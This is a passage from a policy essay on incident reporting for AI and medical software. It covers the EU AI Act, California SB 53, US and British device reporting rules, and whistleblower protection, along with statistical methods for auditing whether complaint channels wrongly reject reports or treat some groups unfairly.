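She then needs a way to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision, can see all the evidence and can reverse the decision. Before that person decides, she should be able to see the evidence and respond. Some people will need help to do this. Complainants who had independent advocates told the ombudsman how much they had helped, and one described an advocate who went through every page with her. Another complainant distrusted the hospital's own advice service because its staff worked for the hospital.

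A developer with tens of thousands of reports can't write to everyone this way. It could send a common explanation to people who reported the same fault, add what it found in each person's case, and keep individual letters for serious harm and for rejected reports.

Appeals also favour persistent people, and someone who expected to be ignored may take the first refusal as confirmation and give up. The organisation should therefore reopen a random sample of rejected reports, whether or not anyone has appealed. If 10% of its rejections were wrong, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong rejection.

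## What the law requires and whom it protects

The law seldom requires an organisation to answer every report and offer an appeal. Most reporting laws require companies to tell a regulator about serious harm. Other people can usually report it too, and some are protected against reprisals, but few have a right to learn the result.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who must report, to whom and how fast | Who else may report |
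|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Applies since 2 August 2026, but probably covers very little before December 2027 | Developer to a national authority: 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest incidents | Anyone, by complaining under Article 85 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | In force since August 2025 | Developer to the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | Companies that build on the model, and people who work with its developer |
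| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services: 15 days | Any member of the public |
| US medical device rules | In force | Manufacturer to the regulator: usually 30 days. Hospital: 10 working days | Anyone, through MedWatch |
| British medical device rules | In force, with shorter deadlines since June 2025 | Manufacturer to the regulator: 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | Anyone, through the Yellow Card scheme |

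### A European duty with little to apply to

Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, concerns serious incidents. These are malfunctions or other incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to report an incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. After a death, a suspected link is enough to require a report. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Nobody has to report back to the patient or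 nurse who first raised the problem.

The causal test disadvantages anyone whose account conflicts with the developer's metrics. The developer is the first to judge whether its system was a likely cause. If its tests look good, it may honestly conclude that the system wasn't, and the regulator would then never receive the report.

Timing is currently a bigger problem. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August. The omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit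 scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. On the most natural reading, Article 73 is in force but applies to almost no systems yet. A risk score that a private hospital already uses could stay exempt from it for years.

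The Act also required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version.

The European Commission's draft (2025) does not cover the separate duty in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. That duty isn't subject to the delay, but its scope is also uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

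### Complaints and whistleblowing in the EU

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, if they have grounds to think someone has broken it. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* requires the authority to take complaints "into account" and follow its own procedures, but doesn't require it to reply.

The same delay limits this right. A complaint has to allege a breach, and most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Someone could complain today about a banned practice, or about a chatbot that doesn't tell users it is AI, a disclosure required since August.

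Complainants may also have trouble finding the right office. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those appointments awaited final adoption.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles some systems itself, including AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines, and most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints about these systems from anyone who gives a name and contact details. Complainants get a reference number, and the office tells them if the matter is outside its remit.

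If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't. An ordinary complainant has no such right. More detailed rules may follow, since the regulation discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) was still a draft in November.

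The complaint tool also excludes breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a separate route for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies have to identify themselves, and the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it. The supplier they complain about can get access to the file, so a small company that depends on one supplier might well decide not to complain.

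People who learn of a breach through their work are in a better position. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026. The directive protects a worker who had reasonable grounds to believe that what she reported was true, even if she was wrong. If her employer then dismisses her and she shows that she had reported a breach, the employer must prove that it had another reason.

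The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* also lets people professionally connected to certain developers report anonymously and answer questions through a secure inbox. They should get an acknowledgement within seven working days and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Insiders therefore have a clearer claim to an answer than members of the public who were harmed, who get a reference number.

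The protection also varies by country. A 2024 Commission report, cited by artificialintelligenceact.eu, found shortcomings in how several member states had put the directive into national law, including its measures against retaliation.

### California, New York and China

Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models, but few people will witness one. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An incident qualifies if, for example, someone dies or is injured because a developer lost control of a model, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The case of a man hospitalised after a chatbot told him to stop his medication would almost certainly fall outside the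 law.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A member of the public who contacts the state has no equivalent right.

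New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count only four jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. China's rules, which date from August 2023, require companies that offer generative AI to give users a way to report problems. Article 15 also requires companies to publish their time limits for replying and to tell users the outcome. As written, these rules give ordinary users more than EU or California law does, though companies may not comply. The rules also require companies to report "illegal content" to the government, which may discourage some users from reporting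 problems.

### Medical device reports in the US and Britain

Medical AI comes under older rules if it counts as a medical device. In the US, a hospital must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death. It normally reports serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days, along with malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Nurses and patients may report any problem through the FDA's MedWatch programme, but the FDA doesn't have to tell them what it concludes.

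Some clinical software is exempt from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition of the exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Bamboo Health relies on an exemption of this kind for NarxCare, so an error in a patient's score may not count as a reportable problem under these rules.

The records also often don't show whether AI was at fault. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

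*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reported events involving 25 devices that use machine learning. In 82% of them, the main problem was with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7% concerned how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to have caused harm. A person in the room can notice a blurred scan but can seldom tell that a model is less accurate for older women, so a lack of reports about that kind of inaccuracy is weak evidence that it is rare.

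In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to 823 devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. This is an average of barely more than one report per device over several years, and a handful of products accounted for most of the reports. US hospitals' own systems miss so many known harms that it's at least as likely that many failures went unrecorded as that the other devices were very safe. Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting system is better suited to devices that break than to models that become less accurate when the patients change.

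In Britain, anyone can use the Yellow Card scheme to report problems with drugs and medical devices, including software. Reporting is voluntary for patients and most health workers. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme. The MHRA uses Yellow Cards to look for safety problems and doesn't settle individual complaints, so a patient who wants a finding about her own case has to go to the hospital or the ombudsman.

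### Who should receive reports about general-purpose AI

Wei and Heim set out seven choices in designing a reporting system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, whether it includes near misses, whether reporting is mandatory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made.

A reporting system's purpose largely determines the rest of its design. Learning requires candid reports, and people are less candid if a report could lead to a fine, but accountability requires a regulator that can impose one. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely serve both purposes, and suggest that doing so may take several separate systems.

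Their best example of a system for learning is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator handed it to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can therefore promise anonymity more convincingly. People who report also get some protection from penalties. As with other anonymous reports, though, nobody can follow up on a report once NASA has removed the names.

The arrangement would suit an AI engineer who wants to admit a mistake. It would help a nurse less, since she has usually broken no rule and is more afraid of her employer than of a regulator. She would benefit from the anonymity but have little use for the protection from penalties. (ECRI's confidential network already offers her something similar.)

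Companies' mandatory reports usually go to regulators, which can check them and order changes. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report to a regulator, especially one that acts on what it hears. But regulators sometimes have a reason not to invite reports, because many incidents could make them look bad.

Some data support accepting reports from many kinds of people. One study estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already submitted. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

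But AI harms are often harder to recognise than bird strikes, so similar programmes for AI probably won't reach 91%. Wei and Heim also chose their nine industries because they had well-developed reporting systems, so their comparison shows what established systems have in common, but not whether those features made them work. The comparison still supports requiring companies to report serious harm to a regulator, while a separate body takes voluntary, confidential reports from everyone else.

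### One nurse under three sets of rules

Suppose a nurse believes her hospital's deterioration score fails to flag patients with dark skin who are getting worse. Her belief is plausible because the score uses blood oxygen readings, and fingertip sensors tend to read too high on dark skin. She has seen six patients with dark skin go to intensive care without an alert. Assume the score counts as a medical device.

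In an EU country, she can tell the hospital, the national authority for medical devices or, if she suspects discrimination, an equality body. The AI Office's whistleblower tool isn't meant for her, because the office doesn't supervise medical devices. She could complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, but the Act's duties for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2028. Even then, Article 73 will cover only breaches of fundamental rights caused by these devices, and medical device law will cover injuries.

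The Whistleblower Directive protects her if she has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law, including the rules on medical devices. A hospital or authority that receives her report through a whistleblowing channel must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. Saying in the first line that she suspects a breach of device safety rules would help, because a manager could mistake "the score seems off for some patients" for a remark about training.

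**In England**, the nurse can report the missed alert to her hospital and, through a Yellow Card, to the MHRA. The Employment Rights Act protects her from dismissal or other mistreatment if she reasonably believes that her report reveals a danger to health and safety and is in the public interest. The MHRA doesn't have to tell her what it finds. If the missed alert seriously harmed a patient, the duty of candour entitles the patient, but not the nurse, to an explanation.

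In California, she can tell the hospital, report to MedWatch or complain to the state's health department. She could also go to the federal health department's civil rights office, because it is illegal for hospitals that take federal money to discriminate. SB 53 doesn't help her because a deterioration score isn't a frontier model.

Her main protection is a state law on health facilities, section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code. If the hospital punishes her within 120 days of her complaint, a court will presume retaliation unless the hospital shows otherwise. Nurses in other states depend on their own state's law, which may be weaker. None of these rules gives her a right to learn whether the score was at fault.

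### Harms that fall between the rules

The nurse's problem doesn't fit an incident form well in any of these places. Suppose the score catches only 50% of deteriorating patients with dark skin, who make up a tenth of the total, and 80% of other deteriorating patients. Overall it catches 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. If the manufacturer promised 75%, the score meets its specification. Each of her six cases is also the kind of miss everyone expects, because the score misses one deteriorating patient in five even when it works normally. The fault is in the difference between the two rates, which an incident form has no place to record because it covers one patient on one date.

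European device law partly deals with this through trend reporting. Manufacturers must tell regulators about a significant increase in incidents that are too minor to report one by one. But a score that has always missed more patients with dark skin would not cause such an increase.

Less serious harms go unreported even when they are easy to describe. A false symptom in an AI-written note, a week's delay in getting pain relief or a nurse's lost day off will seldom reach any of these thresholds. Article 73 also requires actual harm, so a dangerous error that a nurse catches in time doesn't count. The American rules are stricter here, because manufacturers must report malfunctions that could kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again.

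Reporting thresholds are useful because a regulator that had to read every complaint might miss reports of deaths. It would make more sense for developers and deployers to log the reports that fall below them and give the regulator regular totals, broken down by type of harm and patient group. A hospital can write the same requirement into its contract with the supplier without waiting for a new law.

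Patients also have less protection than staff. The EU directive protects people who report what they learn through work, and the British law protects workers, so a patient who fears losing her prescription if she disputes her risk score can't rely on either. California's law on health facilities does forbid retaliation against patients who complain, and lawmakers elsewhere could copy it.

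## Testing whether a reporting channel treats people fairly

A law against retaliation can make complaining safer, but a hospital can obey it and still believe some patients less readily than others. The people who run its reporting channel may not notice, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. An operator or an outside auditor can check for this by re-examining rejected reports, comparing results between groups, submitting matched test reports, or starting from independent records of harm.

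### Re-examining rejected reports

The most direct test is to have someone who took no part in the original decisions review a random sample of rejected reports. If 12 of 100 prove valid, the estimated wrongful rejection rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 20%. If the channel rejected 5,000 reports that year, it probably turned away between 350 and 1,000 valid ones.

US states review samples of refused unemployment claims to check whether the refusals were proper. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) requires each state to sample 150 refusals a year for each of three types, such as refusals over past earnings. An example report in the letter, based on 128 cases, gives an improper refusal rate of 11.6%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over ten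 years were improper.

The investigators read the old file and also conduct new interviews. A reporting channel should do the same, because a reviewer who sees only the first assessor's notes will probably repeat any mistakes in them.

The investigators also record errors that did not change the result. In California in 2023, about 97% of refusals based on earnings contained an error, but only 26% wrongly denied someone a benefit. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in such refusals, so telling assessors to be more open-minded would probably have helped little.

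A similar review looked at Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans use. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* examined a random sample of 250 treatment requests that insurers had refused in one week of June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

Two reporting channels can each be wrong in 12% of their rejections and still reject very different shares of valid reports. Suppose each receives 1,000 reports. If the first correctly upholds 500 and rejects 500, it wrongly rejects 60 of 560 valid reports, or 11%. If the second correctly upholds 100 and rejects 900, it wrongly rejects 108 of 208 valid reports, or 52%. An auditor should publish both the share of rejections that were wrong and the share of valid reports that were rejected.

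To find out whether a channel unfairly discounts some people's reports, an auditor has to re-examine a sample from each group, which makes the test expensive. The test also misses everyone who never reported, and the second reviewer may share the first one's prejudices.

### Comparing upheld rates and waiting times

An easier test is to compare groups by upheld rate, the share of their reports that the channel accepts. Suppose staff uphold 30 of 100 reports from one group and 20 of 100 from another. If the channel treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. With 400 reports from each group and the same rates, chance would produce such a gap only about one time in 900, so the gap probably has some cause other than chance.

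Staff can uphold one group's reports more often than another's without being prejudiced. Suppose they uphold 40% of reports that come with a screenshot and 10% of those without, whoever sends them. If two-thirds of the first group's reports have a screenshot and only one-third of the second group's do, staff will uphold 30% of the first group's reports and 20% of the second's. The rule about screenshots may still be unfair, but the remedy is to change the rule or help people get evidence.

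In *Examining Racial and Ethnic Disparities Among Older Adults in Long-Term Care Facilities*, Lee, Mauldin and colleagues (2020) studied complaints to a local US ombudsman programme for care homes. They found that residents from ethnic minorities were more likely than white residents to have complaints about their rights and less likely to have complaints about their care. Complaints about rights were among the types the programme was less likely to resolve satisfactorily.

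Equal upheld rates don't rule out unfairness either. Suppose staff uphold 30 of 100 reports from each group, but 30 of the first group's reports are valid and 60 of the second group's are. Staff have rejected at least half of the second group's valid reports. The second group could easily have more valid reports if its members expect disbelief and so report only when their evidence is very strong.

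Some gaps are so large that they need an explanation whatever the mix of cases. Between 2011 and 2014, 2% of Black complainants' allegations against Chicago police led to a recommended sanction, compared with 7% for Latino and 20% for white complainants, according to Social Work Today's *Only 2% of Black Chicagoans’ Allegations of Police Misconduct Were Sustained* (2019). *Complaining While Black* (Faber and Kalbfeld, 2019), the study behind those figures, also found that complaints against white officers were less likely to succeed.

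Comparisons of waiting times need to include reports that are still open. Suppose staff close all 100 of one group's reports after 30 days, but close 60 of another group's 100 after 20 days and leave the other 40 open for months. An average over only the closed reports would make the second group look better served.

### What consumer finance complaints show

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards complaints to financial companies, publishes enough data for outsiders to make such comparisons. Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, examined complaints from January 2014 to March 2020. Companies paid the customer in about 5% of these cases. The public data don't include each person's race or income, so Haendler and Heimer used census figures for the person's county.

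| Areas | Complaints that led to a payment |
|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 4.21% |
| Richest fifth | 6.26% |
| Fifth with the largest Black share of residents | 3.95% |
| Fifth with the smallest Black share of residents | 5.92% |

When Haendler and Heimer compared complaints about the same type of product or the same company, the link with income or race shrank by about two-thirds or more. Much of the gap therefore reflects which services people used. The gap could still be harmful, because companies that serve poorer areas might have less generous refund policies.

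The gap between the areas with the smallest and largest shares of Black residents grew from 0.6 percentage points under the Obama administration to 2.5 points under the first Trump administration. Haendler and Heimer suspect that companies expected weaker enforcement and became less generous, especially to customers who brought in less revenue. They had no direct evidence that revenue played a role.

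In 2021 they found little difference between richer and poorer areas in how well people wrote or how often they mentioned wanting their money back. But they had the text of only 39% of complaints. In *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, Haendler and Heimer (2025) used confidential data on nearly two million complaints. They concluded that people with more income and education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, which made companies more responsive to them. When the bureau reviewed companies' responses and pointed out deficiencies, payments rose, but better-off people gained disproportionately.

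If the later study is right, a company could treat identical complaints the same way and still pay richer people more often. Stricter supervision wouldn't fix that by itself. A channel for AI reports could reduce the problem by having staff ask everyone what remedy they want and help them find evidence.

Small gaps in waiting times can matter too. *Examining persistent inequities in financial complaint resolution for older Americans and veterans* (Sun, He and Kejriwal, 2026) analysed 1.27 million complaints to the same bureau. By 2022, the predicted chance of a timely response was 99.4% for the general public and 98.8% for older adults, so older adults' predicted chance of a late response was twice as high.

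In Gruet's *Older Americans and Veterans Wait Longer for Financial Justice*, Kejriwal suggests that many older people's complaints lack information that companies need. Their cases also more often involve matters that take longer to resolve, such as foreclosure and fraud. An auditor should therefore compare waits for similar cases before blaming staff.

### Sending matched reports

Matched reports avoid the problem of differing cases because the auditor writes them and changes only the apparent sender. The best evidence that this works comes from ordinary enquiries to public bodies.

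Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, emailed 19,079 local offices across the US in 2015 with simple questions, such as what documents a parent needs to enrol a child in school. They signed each email with a name picked at random from two typical of white men and two typical of Black men. Offices answered 71.7% of the emails with white-sounding names and 68.0% of those with Black-sounding names. Replies to the Black-sounding names were also less likely to include a polite greeting.

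The gap was 7.4 points at sheriffs' offices, about 4 at libraries and 3.5 at school districts. It was not statistically significant at county treasurers' offices, job centres or county clerks' offices. But the estimate for treasurers was 4 points, slightly above the average for all offices, so the result there was probably not significant because the sample was smaller (1,129 emails), and it isn't good evidence of equal treatment.

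A name can suggest class as well as race, so Giulietti and colleagues sent a second round of emails in which every sender had the same job, estate agent. They concluded that racial prejudice was an important cause of the gap in replies, based on this second round and on signs that Black officials treated Black senders better. Offices answered one of the Black-sounding names about two percentage points more often than the other, so an auditor should use several names for each group.

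The experiment used enquiries, and an office has less reason to resist a question about opening hours than a claim that its software harmed someone. It also measured only whether and how offices replied. To test whether a channel would *uphold* a fictitious report, an auditor would need believable logs and a person for the investigator to interview.

Another obstacle is the number of fake reports required. An auditor would need to send about 2,400 from each apparent group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one Giulietti and colleagues found. The London hospital whose complaints van Dael's team studied received 1,134 a year, so the fake reports would outnumber a year's real complaints by about four to one.

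Even the operators of a large channel may not welcome fake reports sent as a test. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau blames a surge in complaints partly on AI tools that help people flood it with "duplicative and spurious" submissions. A fake report of serious harm could also delay help for someone in real danger.

A safer version of the test uses past reports. With management's agreement, an auditor can take 200 of them, prepare two versions of each with different names, and randomly assign the versions to different assessors as part of a quality check. Suppose the assessors reach different decisions on 20 pairs, and 15 of those pairs favour the same group. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Assessors who know they are being checked may be more careful than usual, so finding no bias is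 weaker evidence than finding some.

When software sorts the reports, an auditor can run thousands of pairs through a copy of it without taking anyone's time. Whether people or software do the sorting, the test can't detect unfairness towards people who never report, or whose writing differs in ways the auditor didn't think to vary.

### Starting from records of harm

The fourth test uses records independent of the channel to identify people who were harmed, then follows what happened to them. The numbers here are invented.

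| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed, according to independent records | 200 | 200 |
| Harmed people who reported it | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) |
| Reports upheld | 45 (75% of reports) | 15 (50% of reports) |
| Harmed people whose reports succeeded | 22.5% | 7.5% |

Comparing only upheld rates would show 75% for group A and 50% for group B. But among all the people harmed, those in group A were three times as likely to have a report upheld, because people in group B were less likely to report and less likely to have their reports upheld if they did. Everyone in the table was really harmed, so unfounded reports can't explain the difference in upheld rates, but better evidence in one group could.

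A clinic that uses an AI scribe could compare a random sample of recordings with the final notes to find errors, then check which of the affected patients asked for a correction and whether staff made it. The clinic would need the patients' permission. Van Dael's linkage study in London and Raval's work on fraud victims show that matching reports to other records is practical, though slow.

Public records can also be slow to appear. Dai and colleagues checked their statistical method against US mortgage data, which come out with a two-year lag. By then, a developer may have replaced the model that made the decisions.

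The test depends on the quality of the records. If staff are less likely to write down harm to one group, that group's unreported harms will be missing from both sources. An auditor can reduce this risk by using records that staff can't filter, such as recordings, laboratory results or payroll data.

### A formal measure of epistemic unfairness

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, proposed in April 2026 to measure unfairness of this kind with a formula. They define a deficit as the gap between an ideal condition, *I\**, and the actual one, *I*:

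deficit = |*I\** − *I*|

For testimonial injustice, *I\** is the speaker's reliability and *I* is the credibility she receives. If her reliability is 0.8 and an assessor treats it as 0.5, the deficit is 0.3. Other injustices have similar gaps. In testimonial smothering, for example, the gap is between what a speaker could safely share under ideal conditions and what she does share.

They then borrow indices that economists use to measure inequality. The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same amount of something and rises as fewer people hold more of it. The dissimilarity index measures how far two groups are separated, for example into different online communities.

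The indices were tested on a simulated social network of 100 agents in two equal groups. Boosting one group's influence increased the difference between the groups in how much attention they received. Boosting a random half of the agents increased overall inequality more, but did not consistently separate the groups. An auditor who used only one index could therefore miss the kind of unfairness that matters most in a particular case.

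The simulation shows that the indices respond to different patterns, but it doesn't show that they can detect injustice in a real channel. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing valid stand-ins for things like credibility is a central challenge. An auditor can't observe a person's reliability directly, but could estimate a group's by re-examining a random sample of all its reports, both upheld and rejected. In the earlier example, where 60 of a group's 100 reports were valid and staff upheld 30, all of them valid, the deficit would be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

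The formula gives the same result if an assessor treats a reliability of 0.5 as 0.8, because it ignores the direction of the gap. For a reporting channel, it makes more sense to keep the sign, so that excessive belief in one group doesn't look like disbelief.

A more serious problem is that an unfair assessor can score better than a fair one when an inequality index is applied directly to credibility. Suppose one speaker's reliability is 0.9 and another's is 0.5. If an assessor believes each speaker exactly as much as they deserve, the Gini index is about 0.14. If the assessor gives both a credibility of 0.5, the index is 0, although this wrongs the first speaker. An index of equal credibility therefore can't replace a measure of whether speakers get the credibility they deserve.

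Quaresmini and colleagues count a deficit as an injustice only when it is systematic and shaped by identity-based prejudice, and they say their measure doesn't fully capture what makes such a deficit wrong. An auditor can use the measure to decide where to look, but it doesn't provide the evidence of injustice that Hummel asks for.

### Collecting identity data without exposing people

Most of these tests require knowing which group a reporter belongs to, and people may have good reasons not to say. Kraft and Newman (2023), in *Complaints about police misconduct have adverse effects for Black civilians*, studied monthly complaints and police stops in New York City. Complaints by white civilians were followed by fewer stops of white civilians, but complaints by Black civilians were followed by more stops of Black civilians. The data are city-wide totals, so they can't show that officers targeted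 the people who complained, but they suggest that complaining can put a whole group at risk.

An operator can reduce the risk by making identity questions optional, asking them after the person submits the report, and storing the answers where assessors can't see them. An outside analyst can link the two files, publish only totals large enough to hide individuals, and then delete the link. The analyst should also report results for people who decline to answer, because they may differ from those who agree.

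Guessing identity from names avoids having to ask people, but it introduces errors. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes one program with a reported average accuracy of around 75% for US ethnicities. If a program mislabeled a quarter of each of two equally sized groups as members of the other, and the true shares of reports upheld were 30% and 20%, the measured shares would be 27.5% and 22.5%. The auditor would need about four times as many reports to detect the gap because it would be half as large. Guessing also takes away people's choice about whether to disclose their ethnicity.

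### When staff uphold reports to meet a target

If managers tell staff to equalise upheld rates across groups, staff can comply without treating anyone more fairly. Suppose staff uphold 20 of a group's 100 reports, all valid, and wrongly reject 10 of the other 80. Management wants an upheld rate of 30%. Careful assessors could reach that by finding the 10 valid reports, but hurried ones might reach it by upholding 10 of the 80 at random, of which only one or two would be valid. Eight or nine people with valid reports would then still have no remedy, and engineers or nurses would have to answer for faults that never happened.

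The best safeguard is to re-examine upheld reports as well as rejected ones. In the unemployment system, investigators check 360 or 480 paid claims a year in each state, as well as refusals, so a state that approved every claim would have fewer wrongful refusals but more wrongful payments. Managers should not set a target for the share of reports upheld, and whoever re-examines the reports should not answer to the head of the channel.

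Staff could also lower the wrongful rejection rate by recording doubtful reports as "withdrawn" or "out of scope" instead of rejecting them. The U.S. Department of Labor leaves withdrawn claims out of its refusal figures, which is reasonable if the claimant chose to withdraw. An auditor of a reporting channel should sample those closures too, and phone some of the people who made the reports to ask whether they meant to give up.
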